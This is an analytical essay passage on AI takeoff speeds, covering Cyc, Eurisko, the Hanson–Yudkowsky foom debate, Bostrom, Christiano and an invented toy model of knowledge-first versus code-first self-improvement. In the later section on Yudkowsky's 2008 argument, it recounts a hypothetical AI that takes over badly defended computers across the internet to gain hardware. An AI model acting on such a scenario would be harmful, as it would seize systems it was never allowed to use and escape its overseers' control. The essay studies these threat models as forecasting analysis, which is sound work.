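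At the end of 1994 the project became a company, Cycorp. In an article also called *CYC*, Lenat (1995) put the work so far at 100 person-years, half of what he and Feigenbaum had estimated for the first stage. Cyc had about 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written statements about them, and had inferred and stored millions more. The amount of knowledge is harder to compare with the earlier estimate, which counted frames, because a frame may contain many statements.

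A decade after Cyc began, people were still entering most of its knowledge. Inference does not count as learning by reading, since it only derives what the entered statements already imply. Cyc does not appear to have ever learned mainly by reading. Papers about it typically described ways to add knowledge and seldom what anyone had done with it. Academics found Cyc difficult to work with, and it was little used in AI research outside the company. It also never proved itself on public benchmarks. OpenCyc, a spin-off, eventually shut down. But the economist Robin Hanson has defended the project.

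Cyc's record counts against the belief that a million or so hand-written statements would be enough for a machine to start learning from books. A machine may need more statements, or people may rely on knowledge that is hard to write as separate statements, such as a sense of how a heavy box feels. But Cyc's record doesn't settle whether a machine will understand human knowledge before it can rewrite itself, because Cyc never learned to read well enough to test how reading would affect its ability to redesign itself. Eurisko doesn't settle the question either, because it modified itself but never had much human knowledge to work with.

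### The bootstrap fallacy

AM and Eurisko became the standard examples for people who dismissed unlimited self-improvement as the bootstrap fallacy. Hall found this ironic because the two programs had come closer than any others to the kind of learning the critics said was impossible. In his 2007 paper, he considered whether there is a level of ability, which he called universality, at which a learner can improve itself without limit.

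One argument against unlimited self-improvement is that no individual mind we know of has managed it. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work at it. People learn a great deal in childhood and then level off. A more theoretical argument is that the faster a machine learns, the narrower it must be. A learner has to favour some kinds of explanation over others or it will take forever, but whatever it favours will mislead it somewhere. Someone who always looks for a mechanical cause may quickly find out why a clock has stopped, but be hopeless at understanding why a bank has failed.

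The first of Hall's two main replies was that evolution also searches for new structures and builds on what it finds. If growing complexity always stopped such a search, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, as AM stalled at half-page definitions. It didn't, which suggests there is some way to keep the search manageable, although Hall could not say what.

Hall thought the scientific community was the most compelling example. A single scientist forgets things, dies, and may cling to a mistaken theory for a whole career, but the community has none of these limits. Its members have different biases, so when most of them are wrong, a maverick may still be right, as Alfred Wegener was about continental drift. Hall saw no upper bound on what science could learn. He concluded that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines,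 and this community could improve itself indefinitely.

The argument refutes the claim that every learning system must stall early. It is less convincing as proof that science has no limit, since a few centuries of growth can't show that growth will continue forever. The example also bears on which ability must come first, though Hall does not draw this conclusion. Science accumulates because scientists can understand one another's work. A community of Euriskos that could not do this would keep rediscovering the same things. Machines might not need human language if they could exchange their internal records directly, but to start from the present state of science, they would first have to learn it from people.

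Hall also suggested that the average person might fall just short of universality. He based this on an estimate that research takes an IQ of about 140 and the fact that about 1 per cent of people become scientists or engineers. This is weak evidence, because the number of scientists also depends on schooling and available jobs. But it led him to ask whether a sped-up AI of average intelligence would merely get a lot of work done, while one as clever as a good scientist would take off.

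The delay Hall describes comes mostly before a community of scientist-level AIs exists, although he expected the need for such a community to slow any takeoff. He estimated that ten years of hardware progress would let a human-level AI run a thousand times faster, read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

After that, the time experiments take might hold such a community back. Lenat and Feigenbaum had pointed out that a million people could not cure cancer in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months or years and its result determines which ones to try next. That limit would matter less for machines improving their own software, though some of their experiments would be slow too.

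## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate over knowledge and design

Hall contrasted the single scientist, whose improvement levels off, with the scientific community, which keeps improving. Robin Hanson, the economist who defended Cyc, had drawn a similar contrast in September 1998, when he and Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list about how fast a seed AI could improve itself. Hanson thought growth was social. He said the whole world economy improves together and no single creature in it improves alone.

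Hanson also argued that although smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, everyone makes the easy, valuable improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. He added that easy improvements with large effects are very rare, and that most growth comes from a great many small ones. He saw the same pattern in people's attempts to write AI programs, and asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of easy, large improvements to its own design.

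Yudkowsky replied that past growth was a poor guide, because evolution improved people, whereas a seed AI would directly improve its own intelligence, which nothing in nature does. He expected its progress to consist of "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". The AI would leap ahead as long as each gain in intelligence made it efficient enough to find the next, then get stuck until people gave it new ideas or more computing power. He thought AI research had gone the same way, with a few breakthroughs, such as Eurisko and neural networks, among a great many useless failures.

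Hanson argued that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, somebody could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was clearly false, so he concluded that progress depends on many little insights, which take years of reading and experience to gather. Yudkowsky answered that the essential insight of general relativity fits into two sentences, although understanding it takes years. Gravity is a curvature of space-time rather than a force, and an object in free fall follows a straight line through it. He called this one big insight into science, a very complex structure.

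The example helps Hanson more than Yudkowsky. A physics student needs years to understand the two sentences because they rest on geometry and mechanics that other people worked out, and Yudkowsky agreed that science contains many small insights. A machine with only the two sentences would be no better off than the student on her first day. But Hanson's test doesn't show that the small insights have to come from reading. People have to read because nobody lives long enough to rediscover everything, and a fast machine might rediscover more by itself.

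They also disagreed about what Lenat's career had shown. Hanson cited Lenat's view that researchers had already found most of the big insights and now had to collect small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wrong and pointed to Cyc's lack of progress. He expected a seed AI to have trouble forming symbols and then designing its own architecture, rather than to be held back by a shortage of facts.

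Hanson accepted that human history contained sudden breakthroughs, but said they had raised growth rates, not levels. The Cro-Magnons did not become a hundred times more numerous within a few years. A savings account whose interest rate jumps from 1 to 5 per cent has almost the same balance the next morning. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had made people smarter, and smarter people had produced more culture and larger populations, but intelligence had never increased intelligence.

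### Why a leader might not stay ahead

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the argument again in late 2008 in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI that rapidly becomes far smarter than anything else. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. The company keeps its improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

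The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools do not seem to have made his team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that even seeing modern tools on a trip to the future would have helped Engelbart much.

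Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. A better text editor saves a programmer time, but she still thinks with the same brain. This explains why Engelbart's group did not take off, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about small insights, because an AI might also need thousands of them to redesign itself.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and small when competitors can learn what the others are doing and share enough standards to copy it. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, but the gains from farming and industry were spread more evenly. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

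### Hanson's case for content

Hanson explained why he took Cyc seriously in *I Heart Cyc*, a post of 1 December 2008. Yudkowsky had recently written that Lenat built Eurisko, perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever, and then started "wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson replied that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should consider the lesson Lenat drew from it. Lenat had concluded that researchers overrate architecture, the design of the mind, and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible, and observed that if architecture matters less, an AI is less likely to take off by improving its own architecture.

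A simple formula shows how this bears on one project's lead. Suppose a mind's power depends on its content C and its design D in this way:

power = C^0.9 × D^0.1

If everyone shares the same content, an AI that makes its design ten times better becomes only about 1.26 times as powerful as its rivals. With the exponents reversed, it becomes nearly eight times as powerful. (The formula and its numbers are invented.) Sharing content therefore keeps a leader close to the others only if design makes little difference to what a mind can do with that content.

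The formula treats content and design as separate, which is probably its main fault. A library gives no advantage to someone who can't read. If one AI learned to understand what it read before its rivals, public knowledge would widen its lead until they caught up.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in the comments about whether Cyc had any knowledge. Yudkowsky proposed replacing all the English names in a program with random symbols to see what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before. Cyc might still have some grasp of "four", but he thought nearly everything else it seemed to know would be fake. Hanson objected that if somebody replaced every word you spoke or heard with a random symbol, you couldn't hold a conversation either.

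Hanson's reply is correct about conversation, but Yudkowsky was asking about the names inside the program. If a woman's private symbol for cats changed from one pattern of neurons to another, she would still recognize a cat on the sofa, because she has seen cats. Cyc had only its other statements. One reader pointed out that a great many statements might be enough. A statement that one unnamed thing is on another could describe a cat on a mat or a dog on a sofa, but further statements about the shape of the first thing's pupils would rule out the dog. In principle, a large enough set of connected statements might have only one sensible interpretation. This is a good reply to the claim that facts without senses can't amount to knowledge, though it doesn't show that Cyc could find that interpretation.

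Yudkowsky also compared Cyc with a chimpanzee. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is-capital-of" and "France", but can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Since the chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, he saw no reason to think that Cyc understood the sentence. Hanson answered that computers can already do many things no one can train a chimpanzee to do. He thought researchers should start with whatever weak ability was most likely to lead to stronger ones, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best choice.

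Hanson thought AIs should be able to use Cyc's statements well before they could use random human texts, because the statements were more structured and easier to parse. He also expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot was nearly as important as Lenat thought. Another reader asked whether anyone imagined an AI that would skip curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web. Language models later learned roughly this way. Hanson was wrong about which form of human knowledge machines would use first, but he could still be right that having a lot of it matters.

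### Yudkowsky's case for design

On the day Hanson defended Cyc, Yudkowsky published *Recursive Self-Improvement*, which divides the causes of progress into five levels. The lowest is a particular problem, such as building a bridge. Above it come knowledge (how gravity works), knowledge of how to find things out (the scientific method), and the brain's own thinking processes. The highest is whatever builds the brain, which for people is natural selection.

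In evolution and in human culture, the improver had stayed about the same, as in the weak self-improvement he had described in 2002. A self-improving AI would connect the bottom level to the top, since the problem it works on is the design of its own mind. In *Hard Takeoff*, published the next day, Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the income from a bond. If y is the amount earned after time t, a fixed investment gives

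y = mt

whereas reinvestment makes the rate of growth proportional to y:

dy/dt = my, with the solution y = e^(mt)

The equation is only an illustration. Yudkowsky noted that computing power was already growing exponentially while human brains stayed the same, and thought it would be very odd if growth followed the same curve once the improving computers were doing the research. He expected an AI's progress either to fizzle out or to explode. A soft takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a very narrow keyhole.

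His examples of progress that fizzled were Eurisko and a compiler that optimizes itself, which speeds up only once. A young AI would also run out of improvements almost immediately, so its programmers would have to keep improving it until its own improvements were large enough to lead to others.

A reader pointed out, however, that the equation for reinvestment allows a wide range of growth rates, depending on m. If m is 0.07 a year, y doubles about every ten years and takes a century to grow a thousandfold. Thousandfold growth takes a decade if m is 0.7, and a year if m is 7. Yudkowsky had defined "fast" as weeks or hours, so he needed either a very high m or one that rises as the AI improves, and the fact that the AI improves itself doesn't establish either.

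He answered a similar objection by comparing the possible speeds of an AI's progress with temperatures. Most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for people, and he likewise expected the AI's progress to be much slower or much faster than human timescales. The comparison would be persuasive if the speed were random, but people build the AI, supply its hardware and do most of the early work on it. That gives some reason to expect its progress to start on a human timescale, even if it doesn't stay there.

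Hanson answered the argument from design most directly in a 2010 post about cities. Land in and around New York was worth about $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how people had organized themselves there, yet nobody understood at a deep level why the city worked so well. He did not expect anyone to discover a theory of cities that would suddenly make one vastly better than the rest, because a good city depends on getting many details right. He argued that minds have the same kind of interdependent parts, so they too improve best gradually.

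The comparison between minds and cities is weaker because an AI could test changes on a copy of its own program, whereas a city planner can't copy New York overnight and move the railway stations to see whether it works better. The AI would still need to know which changes were worth trying and how to recognize a better mind, and every serious test would take time. Testing copies would speed up gradual improvement, but it would not suddenly give the AI a theory of how minds work.

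### The point at which an AI can do AI theory

*Hard Takeoff* states a condition more plainly than Yudkowsky had in 2002. He expected the real explosion, a sudden jump, to come once an AI could work on the theory of AI as human researchers do. The AI would have to be able to rewrite both its own source code and *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook. He thought it would gain this ability at about the time its design could handle whatever human minds handle, even if it was still inexperienced in many subjects.

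The condition brought Yudkowsky much closer to Goertzel's order, in which an AI gains human knowledge first and redesigns itself well after that. He now also expected the decisive redesign to wait for an ability that people acquire through years of study. He could still claim that an AI understands programs better than conversation at every stage, but that claim no longer gave any reason to expect an early takeoff.

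The change is smaller than it looks, partly because Yudkowsky had already written in *Levels of Organization* that only an AI with a concept of intelligence as a whole would reach the last stage of programming skill. He also did not require the AI to learn its theory from books. An AI that worked out the theory for itself would satisfy the condition without reading anything. It might know how to design a mind but not how to keep a shop's accounts, whereas Goertzel expected an AI to get a broad education among people.

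Goertzel and Yudkowsky still differ mainly over the interval between an AI reaching human ability and the start of the intelligence explosion. Goertzel thought an AI would face a very hard problem after it had learned what people know. Yudkowsky expected the explosion to begin as soon as the AI could do the work of a human researcher. He doesn't explain why it should begin so abruptly. Thousands of people can already do AI theory, and each of them improves AI only slowly. An AI has advantages over them, such as speed and the ability to copy itself, but these would help before it matched a human researcher as well as after.

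A reader inferred that if nothing explosive happens until an AI can rewrite an AI textbook, people might have years or decades of warning. Yudkowsky could resist this conclusion because he had allowed that the AI might reach the threshold during a run of improvements that began at a more primitive level. The warning would then be short, and the old order, in which skill at code comes first, could still hold.

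Yudkowsky gave an example of how skill at code might start such a run. An AI running on a thousand processors has thought of many improvements to itself, but will need fifty years to make them. It then reads through the machine code of operating systems and routers and takes over badly defended computers across the internet. Yudkowsky thought this might require only fairly low-grade reasoning applied to millions of bytes. He guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might make the AI improve only ten times faster. That would cut the fifty years to five, which is still not a foom, although he expected the early improvements to speed up the later ones. In this example, understanding code gets the AI more hardware, but the AI still needs AI theory for the decisive redesign.

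### What each man expected

Hanson suspected Lenat was right that a machine would need a large store of human knowledge before it could learn much for itself. On this view, self-redesign might come later and would add comparatively little. Until then, a machine that only drew conclusions and asked questions seemed fairly safe to him, even if it knew a lot. Yudkowsky held that a good design comes before most of the knowledge, because a mind that can derive facts from general principles does not need people to supply them one at a time.

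Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than their arguments suggest. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his scenario, while Hanson objected to the "local" part. In *AI Risk Again*, written after the release of ChatGPT, Hanson still expected a very large acceleration in economic growth, probably within the next few centuries. He thought the transition would take roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. If it doubled every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year.

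Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project would leave the others behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, within weeks or even hours, because the first run of self-improvement would happen in a machine and could not pass through human brains. Hanson expected large parts of the world to speed up together, as they had with farming and industry. He also thought a decade was long enough for ordinary testing to reveal whether the new systems were doing what their owners wanted.

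### Their later verdicts

Yudkowsky has since judged that the debate went his way by a wide margin, writing that reality had turned out "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer" on the scale between him and Hanson. He was unpleasantly surprised that systems had begun to generalize with very little complexity in their design, and that they had improved quickly when people gave them more computing power.

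His verdict is fair on one point. Hanson had compared minds to cities, with many details to get right, and had expected knowledge to come from curated databases before ordinary writing. But the simplicity of the new systems also counts against the mind Yudkowsky designed in 2002, which had five layers and built-in senses. Lenat's point about the importance of content also still holds, because a short learning program became a capable language model only after it had processed an enormous amount of human writing.

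Yudkowsky also conceded that people could scale a system up to human level or somewhat beyond without self-improvement, although he had told Hanson that fast gains would depend on it. He therefore found it more plausible that AI might stay at interesting levels short of superintelligence for a while before a foom began, but he wasn't sure this would help anyone. Goertzel had expected a similar interval, which Yudkowsky had once dismissed.

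Hanson has continued to defend his position. In an interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that AI was probably at least a century away and that most innovation consists of many small advances. As evidence, he noted that academic progress, measured by citations per paper, does not come in large lumps in any field. Citations are an imperfect guide here because they measure what researchers find useful, not what a machine can do. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he added that sudden large advances, techniques that improve abilities across the board, and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare.

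Hanson did not change his mind in a later debate with the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. According to the host's edited transcript, *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, Hanson said it was "not at all crazy" to think people might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100. He also argued that growth depends more on the spread of innovations than on their invention. The host replied that an innovation could spread from one part of a giant AI to another in less than a millisecond. This reply is reasonable if the AI already has most of the world's inventive ability, but they were disputing whether a single AI could get that far ahead. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a discussion of whose predictions were better, one commenter thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the questions. On the few that already seemed clear, though not literally settled, the commenter thought one man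 had been badly wrong and the other basically right.

In *AI Risk Again*, Hanson agreed that a foom was logically possible but thought it very far from anything in past experience. He also said the new chatbots were especially unlike the self-improving agents people feared. That was a fair description of programs that only answered questions, but developers have since built agents on the same kind of model.

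A note Hanson added on 7 March is more relevant to which of the two abilities comes first. Some people had argued that models trained to predict the next piece of text would match or exceed human performance with enough data and hardware. Hanson replied that this would not be enough for a foom. He said that even to attempt one, a system would need to be highly competent at designing and testing alternative architectures, and that it might still fail. In 2008, Yudkowsky had set nearly the same condition for the explosion, saying that an AI must be able to do AI theory.

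## How the order of the two abilities changes the speed of a takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to agreeing on what an AI would have to be able to do before it could take off, but not on how fast it would rise after that. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom offered a simple relation for thinking about speed:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

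Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, and it is like the difficulty of a textbook. A student who studies ten hours a week will progress half as fast through a textbook that is twice as hard.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom gives no units for these quantities, so the relation can organize an argument but can't produce a date. Benthall makes it more definite by splitting the effort in two. One part is proportional to the system's own intelligence, I, and the other is a constant amount from outside, such as the work of a research team. If R is recalcitrance, this gives

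dI/dt = (aI + b)/R

where a measures the system's contribution and b the researchers'. If R is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises in step with I, the top and bottom of the fraction grow together, and the system gains only about the same amount each year. Benthall thinks this second case plausible because a system would find the easy improvements first.

Benthall also writes that Bostrom never mentions that recalcitrance might rise, which isn't quite fair. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he expected diminishing returns from better diets and from drugs that enhance thinking, and eventually from emulated brains too. But he thought recalcitrance might be very low for AI, partly because people have already written so much.

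### The content overhang

Bostrom suggested that an AI that could read quickly and with understanding might read the whole internet and soon become much more capable. This store of existing writing is the content overhang. While the AI is reading it, recalcitrance in Bostrom's relation is very low, so a little effort brings a large gain.

Members of the reading group doubted that an AI would still have much to gain from reading by the time it reached human level. One asked why it wouldn't already have read most of the internet while it was still fairly stupid. Another suggested that an AI below human level might be unable to read, but admitted that someone would then have to explain why the ability arrived so suddenly. A third thought that reading gives only theoretical knowledge, and that real skill comes from practice and setbacks.

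How much of the overhang is left when an AI reaches human level depends on the order of the two abilities. Goertzel's AI learns from people as it develops, so it has used up much of the overhang by then. The AI Yudkowsky described in 2002 could reach human level with most human knowledge still unread, and then gain a great deal at once by reading it. In either case, the AI can gain from the overhang only once, and needs some other way to improve after it has read everything.

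### What each gain returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much an AI gains when it uses each improvement to find the next. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1, as with the dominoes in his 2002 paper.

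Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI. If k is below 1, there is a "fizzle". Suppose, for example, that the return on work is its logarithm to base 10. A million units of work then bring a gain of 6 units, and adding those 6 to the AI's next effort raises its gain by less than three millionths of a unit. If k is slightly above 1, there is a "combustion", in which AIs join a world economy that already grows by reinvestment and gradually speed it up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If k is well above 1, there is an explosion. Yudkowsky thought this likely because human ancestors had become much more intelligent without needing exponentially more evolution for each step, and because an AI could reinvest its gains in a bigger or better brain, which people have never been able to do.

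The speed of growth also doesn't depend on k alone. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI might benefit from a better search routine within an hour, but from a better chip only after someone had built a factory to make it. Yudkowsky therefore reserved the word "explosion" for gains that an AI can reinvest quickly.

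He did not mean the reactor as an argument by analogy, and he pointed out that an AI might look for ways around whatever was slowing it down, whereas uranium doesn't push a control rod back out.

### A toy model of the two orders

A small model can show what the order contributes. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. An AI's capability, I, starts at 0.1. Human level is 1, and 10 stands for something far beyond it. People's work adds 0.1 a year throughout. Once the AI can redesign itself, it adds a further I per year:

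before self-redesign: dI/dt = 0.1

after self-redesign: dI/dt = 0.1 + I

Learning to read adds 0.5 at once, which represents the content overhang.

Suppose first that knowledge comes first, with the AI learning to read at 0.3 and to redesign itself at 1.5. People need two years to bring it to 0.3. Reading then lifts it to 0.8, and two more years bring it to human level. It still can't redesign itself, so people need another five years to get it from 1 to 1.5. After that it climbs to 10 in

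ln((10 + 0.1)/(1.5 + 0.1)) = ln(10.1/1.6) ≈ 1.84 years

If code comes first, the AI learns to redesign itself at level 0.3 and to read at level 1, which is human level. The first two years are the same, but it then needs only ln(1.1/0.4), or about 1.01 years, to reach human level. Learning to read immediately raises it to 1.5, and the remaining growth takes 1.84 years, as before.

| Order | Start to human level | Human level to 1.5 | 1.5 to 10 |
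|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first | 4 years | 5 years | 1.84 years |
| Code first | about 3 years | none | 1.84 years |

The final rise takes the same time in both orders, and the gap above human level differs only by the five-year plateau. On these assumptions, Goertzel and Yudkowsky were right to agree in 2002 that the gap would be smaller on Yudkowsky's route. The plateau matters because people could use it to prepare. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an intelligence explosion would bring challenges much faster than human institutions are designed to handle. Five years might be enough to pass a law and find out whether it works, but 1.84 years probably wouldn't be.

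The final rises match exactly only because reading happens to lift the code-first AI to 1.5. If it never learned to read, it would take 2.22 years to get from 1 to 10. Reading therefore saves it about four and a half months, compared with five years for the knowledge-first AI, because the code-first AI can already add more than 0.5 a year on its own.

The plateau depends on when each ability arrives, not just which arrives first. Suppose the AI learns to read at 1 and can redesign itself at 1.5. It then takes nine years to reach human level, and reading carries it straight to 1.5. Knowledge still comes first, but there is no plateau. There is also no plateau if the AI learns to read at 0.3 and can redesign itself at 1, which is close to the condition Yudkowsky set in 2008. People get the extra time only if the AI reads early and can't redesign itself until well after it reaches human level.

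### Whether stored knowledge makes the rise steeper

One risk of the plateau is that the AI might improve much faster once it starts to redesign itself. An AI that had already read all the research on AI would know thousands of techniques that it would otherwise have to rediscover.

Suppose that reading research triples the AI's contribution, from I to 3I per year. The climb from 1.5 to 10 then takes

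(1/3) × ln(30.1/4.6) ≈ 0.63 years

or between seven and eight months. But it takes this long in both orders, because the code-first AI has also learned to read by the time it reaches 1.5. Stored knowledge does make the rise steeper, but that is no reason to expect a steeper rise from the knowledge-first order in particular.

The two orders would differ if the code-first AI went far beyond human level before it could read. If it learned to read only at level 5, it would need about 1.73 years to get from level 1 to level 10. The knowledge-first AI would then have the steeper final rise, though it would still spend five years on the plateau first.

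The knowledge-first order also makes the start of the rise more abrupt. As soon as the AI can redesign itself, its rate of progress rises 46-fold, from 0.1 a year to 4.6 a year. The code-first AI reaches the same rate in two jumps of about fourfold each, with a year of growth in between. People who had watched a human-level AI improve slowly for five years might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it would never take off, and so fail to use the time they had during the plateau.

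Benthall's analysis of prediction gives some idea of how much reading could contribute. He argues that an AI can get better at prediction in four ways: calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Accuracy can't improve once the calculation is perfect, and hardware limits speed. An AI can't reason its way to better starting assumptions, because these are by definition what it believes before it sees any data. Data has to come from outside. Benthall concludes that an AI can't set off an explosion just by rewriting its own algorithms, and would mainly need more hardware and data.

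On Benthall's view, learning to read should help an AI a great deal, but only once, because existing writing is data that people have already collected. But Benthall's limits are less decisive than they look, because perfect calculation is far out of reach for most real problems, and an AI could improve enormously without coming close to it.

### Whether partial automation makes the rise gradual

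The model's takeoff is abrupt mainly because the AI contributes nothing to its own improvement until it can redesign itself. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues against expecting such a sudden change. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI first, and Christiano thinks it would transform the world almost as much as the better one. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would come before one that is great at it. He expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

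In the model, suppose that between 1 and 1.5 the knowledge-first AI helps its developers enough to add 0.2 times I per year. The plateau then lasts

5 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 1.4 years

instead of five. The change at the end is also milder, because progress speeds up fourfold when self-redesign arrives, rather than sixteenfold. But the whole climb from human level to 10 now takes 3.3 years instead of 6.8. Partial automation makes the takeoff more gradual and gives people an earlier sign of what is happening, but it leaves them less than half as much time.

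Christiano makes a similar point, that a slower takeoff means faster progress because AI has large effects sooner. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, objecting that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so they aren't comparing two routes to the same date. The model partly supports his objection, since it keeps self-redesign at 1.5 with or without the partial help. If the AI could only help until it reached 4.5, the climb to 10 would again take about 6.8 years.

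The result also depends on how much the AI helps. At human level it adds 0.2 a year, twice what the people add. By then it has passed what Bostrom called the crossover, the point at which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example of an ordinary tool that falls far short of this. If Google makes its search 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of their time. If the AI in the model added just 0.05 times I per year, the plateau would still last about three years. AI laboratories have since measured how much their own systems speed up research, and Christiano's argument depends heavily on the size of that effect.

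Even with the stronger help, the takeoff fails Christiano's test if we treat capability as a stand-in for output. From human level, the AI's capability takes 1.4 years to grow by half and then doubles in about eight months, so no four-year doubling comes first. The AI's contribution would have to grow steadily over a longer period, without a jump at 1.5, to produce the kind of takeoff he described.

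A gradual takeoff could still be very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The post compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the points next to it.

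### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay in September 2021. He agreed that weaker systems would come first but denied that their effects would be proportionate to their abilities. He pointed to three earlier inventions. An hour before Fermi's reactor became critical, it was almost critical but produced very little power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not slower aeroplanes. No one released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95 per cent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

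Yudkowsky compared two self-improving AIs with nearly identical designs, one with a k of 0.999 and the other with a k of 1.001, where k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. In the first, the process dies out, while in the second it grows without limit. This is correct, but it supports a sudden change in the eventual outcome better than a sudden change in speed. With k at 1.001, the process takes about 693 rounds to double. If a round took a day, the AI would need almost two years to double its rate of progress, so people would have time to notice. For the speed to change suddenly, k would have to rise well above 1 soon after passing it, or the rounds would have to be very short.

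Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what human evolution implies for AI. Chimpanzees have brains fairly similar to ours, but they can't build any part of a spaceship. Christiano thought this a poor guide to AI, because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every version of an AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky replied that the example shows that a small change in the design of a mind can make it far more general. I think he is right that such changes exist, but this doesn't tell us whether developers will find one late and all at once, or early, when the rest of the system is too weak for it to matter much.

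Christiano then asked why an AI should overtake human researchers only when it can double its capability in ten seconds. He expected it to overtake them when it was about as fast as they were, just as human culture overtook biological evolution when it became as fast as evolution, not infinitely faster. Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't sure he could translate "roughly as fast as the humans" into his own terms, and doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress. These are fair objections about measurement, but they don't explain why the AI's contribution should jump from almost nothing to overwhelming.

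As an exception, Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were prevented from using it, and then changed their minds. This would look much like the knowledge-first run of the model, with a long plateau and a sudden rise. A plateau caused by people holding back is less secure than one caused by the AI's lack of ability, because people can stop holding back whenever they choose.

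Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a measure. He expected regulations and slow institutions to keep economic growth at its usual rate until an AI was powerful enough to get around them. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes how fast the models improve from how fast the economy changes, which depends mostly on adoption and other bottlenecks. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that even the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth exponential curve in the figures for British output. The post offers this in support of Christiano, but the example equally suggests that smooth output growth is weak evidence against a drastic change in technology.

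Christiano's forecast has held up well, at least on programming. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and much faster coding well before any takeoff. *Lossy self-improvement* calls today's coding assistants superhuman and says they are making AI research much easier in many ways, but argues that this will not lead to a fast takeoff.

### Computing power, experiments and rising difficulty

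In the model, an AI turns its capability directly into progress, and nothing else slows it down. A thought experiment in *What about the Singularity?* (2006), by the AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers, shows how much this can leave out. His laboratory builds a human-level AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, and everyone goes home at noon on Friday. By noon on Monday, the AI has had more than 8,200 years to think. Kuipers thought it would most likely have gone mad from boredom, but that if it hadn't, it might be somewhere beyond our imagination.

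If the AI needs a day of computing to train and test each new design, however, it can try only three in a row that weekend. It has more than 2,700 years to think while each test runs, which must help, and with enough computers it can test many designs at once. But the limit that Lenat and Feigenbaum described still applies, because each result determines what to try next. The length of the final rise might therefore depend more on how long experiments take than on the order of the two abilities.

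Computing power could have a similar effect. One member of the reading group reasoned that if each round of improvement required new chips, and people had to help make them, the takeoff would be slow or moderate. If a lot of suitable hardware already existed, the AI might go through many rounds before needing more. Another member pointed out that for some important problems, such as finding the best schedule for a large set of tasks, the work is thought to grow exponentially with the size of the problem. An AI with a thousand times the computing power could then handle only slightly larger cases. This member conceded that programs for such problems had become much better in practice over the previous decade.

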